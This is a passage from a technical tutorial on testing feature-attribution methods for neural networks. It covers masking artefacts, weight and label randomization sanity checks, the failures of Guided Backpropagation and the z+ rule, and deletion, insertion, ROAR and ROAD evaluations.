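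A quick test for masking is to run the model on a fully masked input. This input contains no evidence from the original, so a confident prediction must come from the fill, the shape of the mask or the model's built-in bias toward some class. If a scan model classifies a black image as "healthy" with 95% confidence, blacking out any patch may push the prediction toward "healthy". Even if the result is reassuring, the model may still fail on partly masked inputs. For example, the sensor model $g$ returns 0 on the fully masked input (0, 0) but 11 on the partly masked input (1, 0).

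These checks can show that a query is unrealistic, but the model may still handle it well. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore also check whether the gradients become less stable away from the data and whether the attributions change with a more realistic path. For masking, the equivalent is to repeat the attribution with another fill. If the important features stay the same, the unrealistic inputs probably did little harm in this case.

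### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fill gaps with a generative model | That the generator produces plausible content without restoring the evidence | A second model, which must run for every masked input |
| Train the model with masks | That the retrained model relies on the same evidence as the old one | A training run, and access to the model and its data |
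| Correct the outputs, as MCal does | That a linear correction is enough | Pairs of complete and masked inputs, and access to raw scores |
| Route the path through real cases | That the data contain enough suitable cases | A search for each path, and gaps between the cases |
| Route the path through a generative model | That the generator has learned the data manifold | A second model and a longer calculation |

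Generative infilling gives the most natural images. By default, LIME fills a missing superpixel with its average colour. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) instead uses LaMa, a model that fills gaps in photographs, and lets the user enlarge the gap around each superpixel. A wider gap presumably helps by removing edge pixels that LaMa could use to reconstruct what was there. According to *Activation-Deactivation* (2025), infilling methods have moved from older kinds of generative model to diffusion models.

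More realistic images don't guarantee better attributions. If someone removes a dog's nose from a portrait, a good inpainting model will put a nose back, because the rest of the face implies one. The prediction then hardly changes, so the nose gets almost no credit even if the classifier relies on it. A fill is easier to judge when it has a narrower purpose. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replaced lesions with healthy tissue. This tests what the model would predict without the lesion, and a radiologist can check whether the tissue looks right.

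A generator that replaces removed features with values that are likely given the remaining features performs conditional removal, so it has the drawbacks described in the previous section. For example, with the two heat sensors, it would never produce (1, 0), so $f$ and $g$ would get the same attributions.

A generator can also add evidence that wasn't in the input. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, train a network to turn a masked series, such as a heart recording, into a realistic one before the classifier sees it. They claim that penalizing differences from the real data eliminates unrealistic inputs, but a penalty only makes them less likely. The network is also trained to preserve the classifier's original prediction, so it may add signs of that class that were absent from the unmasked part of the recording.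 Sarpong and Commey warn more generally that the extra model needs its own validation. One test is to mask the whole input and check whether the classifier still predicts the original class from the generator's output.

Training with masks addresses the cause of the problem, because masked inputs are no longer new to the model. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the image patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable under masking. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs. But the explanation then describes the retrained network, which may rely on different evidence than the original. Developers can avoid this by training with masks from the start and deploying that model, but an auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have that option.

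Some models can process an incomplete input without having the missing parts filled in. Jain and colleagues found that leaving masked patches out of a vision transformer's input reduced the bias more than blacking them out did. But a model's built-in handling of missing values can also increase the bias, as Sridhar and colleagues found with XGBoost on two of their three tabular datasets. A later section covers removing tokens from language models.

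### When unrealistic inputs may occur after all

One can object that a model's behaviour off the data manifold is as much a part of the model as its behaviour on real data, and that an attribution shouldn't hide that behaviour. If one of the heat sensors fails, the input (1, 0) becomes possible, and $g$ may return 11. The marginal attribution of −2.5 for the second sensor would at least have shown that $g$ depends on that sensor.

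Experiments in *DECAF* (You, 2026) support this objection. *DECAF* trained image classifiers on simple rendered scenes, encouraging some to react to floor colour in partly visible images and others to ignore it. Floor colour had little effect on the predictions once the whole image was visible. The paper's method compares a model's outputs on two versions of a scene as they gradually become visible, and defines "fragility" as any difference that appears during this process but is gone once the scenes are complete. Fragility closely tracked how often changing the floor colour altered the predictions in separate tests. Models that behave alike on complete images can therefore differ consistently and measurably on incomplete ones.

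You's study also found that such responses depend strongly on the procedure. In tests of 72 models on natural photographs, changing only how the images became visible raised the total response by nearly 80%. The part that agreed with the final difference in output barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. A user who reads the total response as importance would therefore get a much larger number from the same model and photographs. According to the study, fragility alone doesn't prove that unrealistic inputs are the cause, since a model's output may also fluctuate when a case is close to its decision boundary.

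The objection is right about the model, but it doesn't justify every unrealistic query. Black squares are a reasonable test for a camera whose lens may get dirty, but not for a scanner whose images are always complete. When users expect a particular change in the inputs, they should run the model on examples of that change and report the outputs directly. For the sensors, the output of 11 at (1, 0) is more useful than an attribution of −2.5, which averages it with other cases. Someone can also exploit an explanation's reliance on unrealistic queries to misrepresent a model deliberately, so an auditor has reason to inspect the queries even if the inputs are unlikely to change.

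## Testing whether the attribution depends on the trained model

An attribution can avoid unrealistic inputs and still have little to do with what the network learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, is the extreme case because it uses no network. On a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and a viewer who expects a classifier to rely on the bird could easily mistake the outline for a good explanation.

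Looking at more maps doesn't solve the problem. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a strange-looking map may come from a faulty network or a faulty attribution method, and a viewer can't tell which. A sensible-looking map can also mislead, because the method may fail to show that the network relies on the background.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed randomizing a trained network's weights and checking whether the saliency map changes. It should change, because randomization destroys what the network learned. This differs from the shift test for baselines, where the attribution should stay the same because the model's behaviour does.

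### Randomizing weights and labels

In the weight test, the user computes a map for an image on the trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one closest to the output) with random numbers, and computes the map again. The user then randomizes the next layer down, and continues until the whole network is random, measuring after each step how similar the new map is to the original. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the others as trained, to isolate how much the map depends on that layer.

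In the label test, the user shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network with the same architecture. The shuffled labels have no connection to the images, so the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. If a method produces the same map for a CT scan after the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses, that map can't explain how the scan relates to its diagnosis. Unlike the weight test, the label test requires a full training run.

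They ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Four measures compared the maps:

- the rank correlation of the attributions, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other
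- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps (HOG)

To check these measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared real maps with random noise, and all four stayed within 0.005 of zero.

The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM makes a coarse heatmap by weighting the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. Neither method's map changed under weight randomization on any network or dataset. For an Inception v4 network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually the same after every weight was randomized. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation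 map changed somewhat but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer would probably have accepted it.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible in the attribution map after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. However, the rank correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

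### Why Guided Backpropagation returns the same picture

To compute a gradient, software works backwards from the output. At each ReLU, it sets the gradient to zero if the unit was inactive for the input image. Guided Backpropagation also sets every negative gradient that arrives from the layer above to zero. This extra step makes the maps much cleaner. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that this step also makes the calculation partially recover the input image.

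For example, suppose eight filters read a patch of two pixels, (1, 0), and two filters have each of the weight patterns (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the four filters whose first weight is 1 respond positively, so the ReLU sets the other four responses to zero. The layer above multiplies each response by a random output weight. The table shows the result for two draws of the output weights.

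| Output weights of the (1, 1) pair | Output weights of the (1, −1) pair | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.7 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (1.1, 0.1) |
| 0.4, −0.6 | 0.5, −0.2 | (0.1, −0.5) | (0.9, −0.1) |

The gradient changes completely between draws, but Guided Backpropagation returns roughly the patch both times. A filter is active only if it points broadly towards the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters with positive weights only, so their shared direction accumulates and their differences mostly cancel. The gradient also uses negative output weights, which cancel the shared direction too.

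Nie and colleagues prove that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer of random Gaussian weights, the Guided Backpropagation map approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, regardless of the class being explained. The plain gradient approaches random noise. Small filters make it easier to recover the image. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, on the order of 1,000 filters bring the estimation error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues also extend the argument to deeper networks.

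The proof doesn't apply directly to trained weights, which are no longer independent random draws, so the evidence for them is experimental. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16, an image network, to compute maps of a tabby cat for the predicted class and for several others picked at random. The gradient maps differed greatly between classes, while the Guided Backpropagation maps were almost identical. The maps were also almost identical for DeconvNet (also called deconvolution), an older method that filters the backward signal but doesn't apply the ReLU's own mask.

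### Backward rules that lose the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many other methods with modified backward rules also fail. Among these, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common setting of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the $z^+$ rule, which divides each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones.

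Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer of a small network uses

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An explanation of the first class starts with relevance (1, 0), and an explanation of the second starts with (0, 1). After one layer, these become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), which still differ clearly. After five layers, they are (0.430, 0.570) and (0.428, 0.572), so the user gets nearly the same map for both classes. Changing the top layer's weights would have just as little effect on the map.

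Sixt and colleagues prove this for any long product of non-negative matrices, provided that the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. The product approaches a rank-one matrix, $c\gamma^T$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by it gives $c(\gamma^T v)$, a multiple of the same vector $c$, so the later layers can change only the size and sign of the map. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which also removes differences in size. The LRP maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable on a photograph of both animals.

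The theorem doesn't explain Guided Backpropagation. Removing negative gradients makes its backward pass nonlinear, so the pass is no longer a simple product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and cite Nie and colleagues' account. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes one theory to cover both cases that doesn't require non-negative matrices.

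Both failures come from assuming that a modified backward pass still carries information about the later layers. Developers of these methods had argued that a sensible explanation of each layer, passed down in sequence, adds up to an explanation of the network. The chain rule guarantees this for the true gradient, but nothing guarantees it for a method that changes the backward rule at each layer.

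DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass Sixt and colleagues' tests, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they are propagated back through the network. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. The basic LRP rule does not converge on ordinary ReLU networks, where it is equivalent to gradient times input. Another common LRP setting, which subtracts some negative relevance, still converged in the experiments. A user who reports only that a map comes from "LRP" therefore omits the rule setting, which determines whether the map can explain the predicted class.

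### How the similarity measure can decide the verdict

Gradient times input gives mixed results because it multiplies the gradient by the input. As an example, we can compare a trained network with a randomized one on a four-pixel image, $x = (8, 4, 1, 0.5)$.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trained gradient | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
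| Random gradient | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Trained gradient times input | 4.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Random gradient times input | −2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

In absolute value, both products rank the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4, so their rank correlation is 1.0 and the method seems to ignore the network. With signs, the trained order is 1, 3, 4, 2 and the random order is 2, 3, 4, 1. The rank correlation is then −0.8, and the method seems to pass easily. The absolute values of the two gradients alone also have a rank correlation of −0.8, so the perfect agreement between the products comes entirely from the input. (With independent random gradients and many pixels, the signed correlation would be close to zero. The −0.8 is an accident of having only four.)

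Signed measures can also mislead. In Sixt and colleagues' experiments, randomizing the last layer sometimes only flipped the sign of an LRP map, which changes the signed correlation from 1 to −1. If half of the random draws flip the map and half leave it unchanged, the average correlation is zero, the same as for a method that returns an entirely new map each time. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

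The right measure depends on how people will read the map. If they see a heatmap of absolute values, the absolute correlation describes what they see, and a value of 1.0 means they could not tell a trained network from a random one. If they use the signs, such as to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, the signed correlation matters too.

### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make an attribution method fail this test. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two networks' maps would then be similar even if the attribution method were perfect. Most ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object, so they may have the same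 problem.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder: it influences both the trained network and the images used for the test. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average over several tasks that the image could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test corresponds to using only the natural task.

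Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew where the evidence was. In one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned ResNet18 to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network, but both pictures on a random one. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test on these tasks.

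These results show that Guided Backpropagation maps can depend on training, but they don't address the main criticism of the method, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks whose early layers also differed, and Guided Backpropagation depends on those layers. They did not test whether the maps change when only the last layers change. A harder test would use a network that can classify both photographs, and check whether the map moves from the espresso to the baboon when the user requests a map for the other class. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their example maps by eye. Still, their objection about MNIST is sound, and they fairly conclude that a test both methods can pass is too weak to choose between them.

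Binder and colleagues (2023) object to randomizing layers from the top down. The layers below the randomized ones keep their trained weights, so a channel that responded strongly to the image still does, and it will probably still dominate the output. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and the random weights above them come from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The stronger channel then makes the larger contribution, in absolute value, in about 94% of draws. If the trained network also relied on that channel, a correct attribution would highlight it both before and after randomization, and this would lower the method's score on the test.

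Adebayo and colleagues' analysis gives another reason to expect some similarity. They consider a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant in uniform regions and changes at edges, so the gradient map shows edges for almost any filter, trained or random. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 after randomization therefore does not prove a fault. Neither argument explains a signed correlation close to 1, because random weights are negative half the time and should change many signs.

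Another weakness is that noise can get an ideal score. A program that seeded a random number generator with the network's weights and returned its output as a map would pass both tests perfectly. Once a method has clearly passed, lower similarity doesn't make it better, so researchers shouldn't rank methods by it.

Hedström and colleagues have proposed two fixes for the test. The first averages each map over several slightly noisy copies of the input before the comparison, so that a noisy method no longer benefits from its noise. The second replaces the similarity measure with the entropy of the map's values, which measures the map's complexity, and checks whether it rises after the whole network is randomized. This removes the choice between signed and absolute correlation, but it assumes that a random network should produce a more complex map than a trained one.

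### SplitLRP: a fault in the method or in the test?

Researchers still regularly use the weight test when they introduce a method. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) found that the rank correlation fell as more layers of a ResNet-18 were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found more similarity with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation than with the rank correlation for a vision transformer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both randomization tests to networks that locate objects in a picture.

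A failure by a new method is more informative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained network $f$ as the difference of two networks, $f = g - h$, whose weights are all non-negative, and applies existing kinds of attribution to this pair. SplitLRP is its version of LRP, and SplitCAM combines activations and gradients. Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights of the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16 with random noise and measured how similar the maps remained on photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines.

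| Method | Edge directions (HOG) | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM, six versions | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |
| SplitLRP, four versions | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |

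SplitLRP put the pixels in almost exactly the same order whether the last three layers were trained or random, yet it appears more sensitive than Integrated Gradients on SSIM. A change of scale could explain this contradiction. Multiplying every value in a map by 0.4 leaves the pixel order unchanged but lowers the SSIM with the original to about 0.48. An analyst who reported only SSIM would have missed how little SplitLRP's pixel order depends on the training of those layers.

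The fault is most likely in the method, because the known objections to the test don't explain this result. Strong activations in the lower layers could preserve the sizes of attributions, but Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were tested with the same lower layers and photographs, and their signed correlations fell to about 0.1. Zimmermann and Loho themselves blame the non-negative weights, which make gradients so large that changes in the final layers hardly matter. This is close to the situation in Sixt and colleagues' theorem.

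A further explanation is that SplitLRP propagates relevance from the output of $g$, not from the prediction $g - h$. If $g$ is 1,000.8 and $h$ is 1,000, the network's score is 0.8, but an accurate attribution of $g$ mostly describes the 1,000 that $h$ cancels. Zimmermann and Loho observe that the gradient maps of $g$ and $h$ look very similar, which fits this account. SplitLRP could therefore explain $g$ reasonably well but explain the network's decision poorly.

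Its maps still look convincing. In one version, the highest-ranked pixel fell on the object in 87% of photographs, compared with 80% for Integrated Gradients. Photographed objects tend to have strong edges and textures, so a map can highlight them without information about the predicted class.

Zimmermann and Loho also write that SplitCAM and its relative SplitGrad were less similar after randomization than all other methods, particularly in rank correlation and SSIM. The table supports this only for SSIM. On rank correlation, gradient times input scored lower than every version of SplitCAM, and on edge directions, SplitCAM was far more similar than the gradient methods.

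### Running the test and interpreting the result

A map that fails this test can't be used for any purpose that depends on the randomized layers. If randomizing the last layer doesn't change the map, the map can't explain why the network scored one class above another, because the last layer computes those scores. It also can't help an engineer find an error in that layer. The map may still depend on earlier layers or on the architecture, and Adebayo and colleagues accept such maps for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

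Passing the test shows only that the attribution changes with the weights. Integrated Gradients passes even with a baseline in the wrong units, because its values still depend on the gradients. Occlusion passes even if the black squares cause most of the change in the prediction. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) similarly found that, across 11 image networks, pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights but didn't consistently make them match the regions experts had marked.

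Before comparing maps, the user should confirm that the randomized network's output has changed. Many modern networks have connections that carry a signal around a block, so small random weights inside one block may change the output very little. The image, the class, the baseline and the removal rule must stay the same, or a difference between the maps could come from one of them instead of from the weights.

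The similarity score also needs two reference values. The upper one is the similarity between two runs of the attribution on the unchanged network, which will be imperfect for methods that draw random samples. The lower one is the similarity that the input alone produces. For gradient times input, this can be measured by replacing the gradient with noise, as Adebayo and colleagues also did. If two runs on the trained network have a correlation of 0.95 and the noise version has a correlation of 0.60 with the original, a score of 0.62 after randomization would be a pass, even though it looks high, and a score of 0.93 would be a failure.

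Several random draws of the weights are necessary, because a single draw may resemble the trained weights or flip the map's sign. It is best to look at the scores for each draw and image before averaging them, because a cluster near 1 and another near −1 indicates a map that changes only its sign. Signed measures also require signed maps, but Captum, a popular attribution library, returns absolute values for plain gradients by default.

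Computing the map for another class is a useful extra check that requires no change to the weights. It would have shown within minutes that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule barely change with the class. The check works best with many classes, because in a network with two classes whose scores are exact opposites, the second map is just the first with its signs reversed. A later section describes similar controls for language models.

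The report should list the layers randomized, the distribution of the new weights, the number of images and draws, and the change in the network's output. It should also give signed and absolute correlations with their reference values, and name the exact backward rule if the method has one. Example maps are worth including if the user chose the images before seeing the results.

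## Testing an attribution by deleting features

An attribution can pass a randomization test and still rank the features in the wrong order. Researchers usually check the order by deleting the highest-ranked features and measuring how far the model's output falls. The output should fall quickly if those features produced the prediction. But researchers must again choose what to replace each deleted feature with, so the test depends on the same kind of choice as the attribution it is supposed to check.

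### How deletion and insertion tests work

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two standard versions, partly so that researchers would not have to ask people whether an explanation looks right. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few percent of pixels, with a fill value and run the model.
3. Replace the next ones as well, and continue until only the fill is left.
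4. Add up the outputs. A low total means that the output fell early, which counts as a good result.

An insertion test starts with an input made entirely of the fill and puts the real features back, highest-ranked first. Here a high total is good. If $u_{1:i}$ is the set of the $i$ highest-ranked features and $\Pi(x, S)$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced, the two scores are

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\bigr), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\bigl(\Pi(x, \neg u_{1:i})\bigr),$$

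where $\neg u_{1:i}$ contains all the other features.

The model $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ outputs 8 at the input (5, 1). The gradient is (1, 3), which ranks $x_2$ first, while gradient times input is (5, 3), which ranks $x_1$ first. The table gives the deletion score of each ranking under two ways of deleting a feature.

| Deleting a feature means | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
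| Setting it to zero | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 | Gradient times input |
| Lowering it by one unit | 7 + 4 = 11 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Plain gradient |

We know everything about this model, and neither ranking is wrong. The test prefers whichever one matches its own way of deleting.

For this input, lowering each feature by one unit is the same as using the fill value (4, 0). Integrated Gradients returns (1, 3) with baseline (4, 0) and (5, 3) with baseline (0, 0), so each version scores better on the test that uses its own baseline as the fill. The same holds for every linear model, because replacing feature $i$ with $c_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, which equals the feature's attribution against the baseline $c$. This also helps explain why Schut and colleagues saw the black baseline go from best to worst when they changed the fill from black to white.

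### Eleven fill values on one network

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for linear models with any number of features. When deleted features are set to zero, any method that ranks features by $w_i x_i$ gets the best deletion score. These methods include gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and RISE, which scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that keep it. In the proof, the first deletion lowers the output at all $d$ steps, the second at $d - 1$ steps, and so on, so the total is lowest when the largest drops come first.

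Their other proposition has a sign error. They claim that the plain gradient gets the best deletion score if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature. This noise averages +0.5, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive. In the example above, the gradient's order gives average outputs of 9.5 and 10, while the opposite order gives 8.5 and 10 and so scores better. The proposition is correct if the noise lowers the features on average, for instance if it lies between −1 and 0. If the noise averages zero, all feature rankings tie for a linear model. The general conclusion still holds, since the best method depends on the fill in any case. The error doesn't affect their experiments, because the uniform fill there replaces pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them.

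In the experiments, Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs and scored them with 11 fills:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, and the mean or median colour of the dataset
- the mean colour of the image itself
- uniform or normally distributed noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled either locally or across the whole image
- the image with the strengths or the positions of its spatial frequencies scrambled.

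On ResNet50, the deletion rankings changed so much with the fill that a researcher could choose a fill to favour a particular method. The insertion rankings were much steadier. On a vision transformer, the deletion rankings were just as unstable, and the insertion rankings depended on the fill somewhat more than they had on ResNet50.

Picard and colleagues think the steadiness of insertion, which looks like an advantage, comes from its reliance on unrealistic images. At each step they measured how far the image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal features, and they marked the steps in which each test collects 80% of its score. Deletion collects most of its score on images close to real photographs, while insertion collects most of its score on images far from them. They summarise this as 80% of the insertion score coming from out-of-distribution inputs, but 80% is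 the cut-off they chose, not a precise measurement of the unrealistic share.

The result makes sense because insertion starts from pure fill. With a good ranking, the output rises while most of the photograph is still missing, and much of the score comes from those early steps. According to Picard and colleagues, insertion therefore favours methods that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, whatever the fill. If so, results from 11 fills can agree because they share this bias. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for the same reason, and adds that insertion favours spread-out maps, which restore more secondary evidence early.

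Combining the deletion and insertion tests doesn't remove the problem. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and Kim and colleagues used this difference in their comparison of baselines. Picard and colleagues tried it with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods, and the methods' rankings still changed with the fill.

### Removing information while staying realistic

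A good fill should remove the information in a region without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's raw scores fell, and realism by the distance to the nearest training image. The fills that removed more information also moved images further from the training data, and none did well on both measures. Given only the fill, the network still predicted some class confidently for most of the fills they tried.

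Generative infilling looks more natural, but it can put the deleted evidence back, as with the dog's nose in the section on unrealistic inputs. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a diffusion model rebuilt an image with the same content from a structured mask and from a random one. The rankings behind the two masks would then get the same deletion score, so the test could not distinguish a careful attribution from a random one.

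Picard and colleagues propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the image. They search for an image that makes all the features just before the network's last layer equal to zero:

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \bigl\| f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr) \bigr\|^2.$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of spatial frequencies into an image. The frequencies' strengths $r$ are fixed at the dataset's average, so the fill has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail. The search changes only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the detail appears. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives no evidence, so its scores come only from its constant terms.

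This fill gave a better trade-off than the existing ones, partly because of how realism is scored. The score measures distance in the network's features, and an image whose features are all zero can be no further from the training data than the size of the smallest feature vector in that data. The search for such an image may not reach zero, however. Each network also gets its own fill, so a difference in deletion scores between two networks could come from the fills. Most importantly, a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting rankings are correct, since nobody knows the correct ranking for these photographs.

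### Retraining the model after deletion

If the problem is that the model has never seen inputs with deleted features, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, and train a new network from scratch on the modified images. If the attribution is good, the new network should have low accuracy. They train five networks for each setting to average out the randomness of training.

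Random deletion shows how much retraining can matter. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered test images correctly, while one trained on altered photographs classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% for intact images. Most of the fall without retraining therefore happened because the images looked unfamiliar to the model, since the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of them.

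On ROAR, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every fraction of pixels removed on all three datasets, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions of noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared attributions.

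But ROAR scores a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose an alarm reads only the first of the two identical heat sensors from the section on unrealistic inputs. A correct attribution gives that sensor all the credit. ROAR deletes that sensor's reading from the data and trains a new alarm, which learns to read the other sensor and works perfectly. An attribution that wrongly credited the other sensor would get the same score.

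Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained models differ from the original, and that accuracy under ROAR may not drop until every redundant feature is gone. They argue that if accuracy does fall, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model, especially if a random ranking causes a smaller fall. That is reasonable for a large fall, but a small one is weak evidence about the attribution. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. That may be enough for researchers who want to know which measurements carry information about a disease, but not for an engineer who needs to know which inputs a deployed model uses.

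### Information in the shape of the deleted region

A retrained network can also learn from the deletions themselves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the network can use the positions of the missing pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this effect can be large.

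Their example is a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A perfect attribution marks the object, so ROAR deletes the object and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network uses the hole's position to classify the image and stays fully accurate, so ROAR gives the perfect attribution the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of deleted pixels and $x'$ the modified image, then

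$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should depend only on $I(x';C \mid M)$, the class information in the pixels that remain. The term $I(M;C)$ is the information in the mask's shape, and $I(M;C \mid x')$ is the part of it that the modified image conceals. If a single colour fills all the deleted pixels, the network can detect where they were, so the image conceals nothing. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contribute 0 bits and the mask contributes 1 bit, which is enough to determine the class.

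They measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the deletions. It replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

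Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by deleting the most relevant pixels first, and again by deleting the least relevant first. A good method should do well both times, but whether the tests agreed depended heavily on how the deleted pixels were filled in. The table gives rank correlations between pairs of tests.

| Tests compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
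| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

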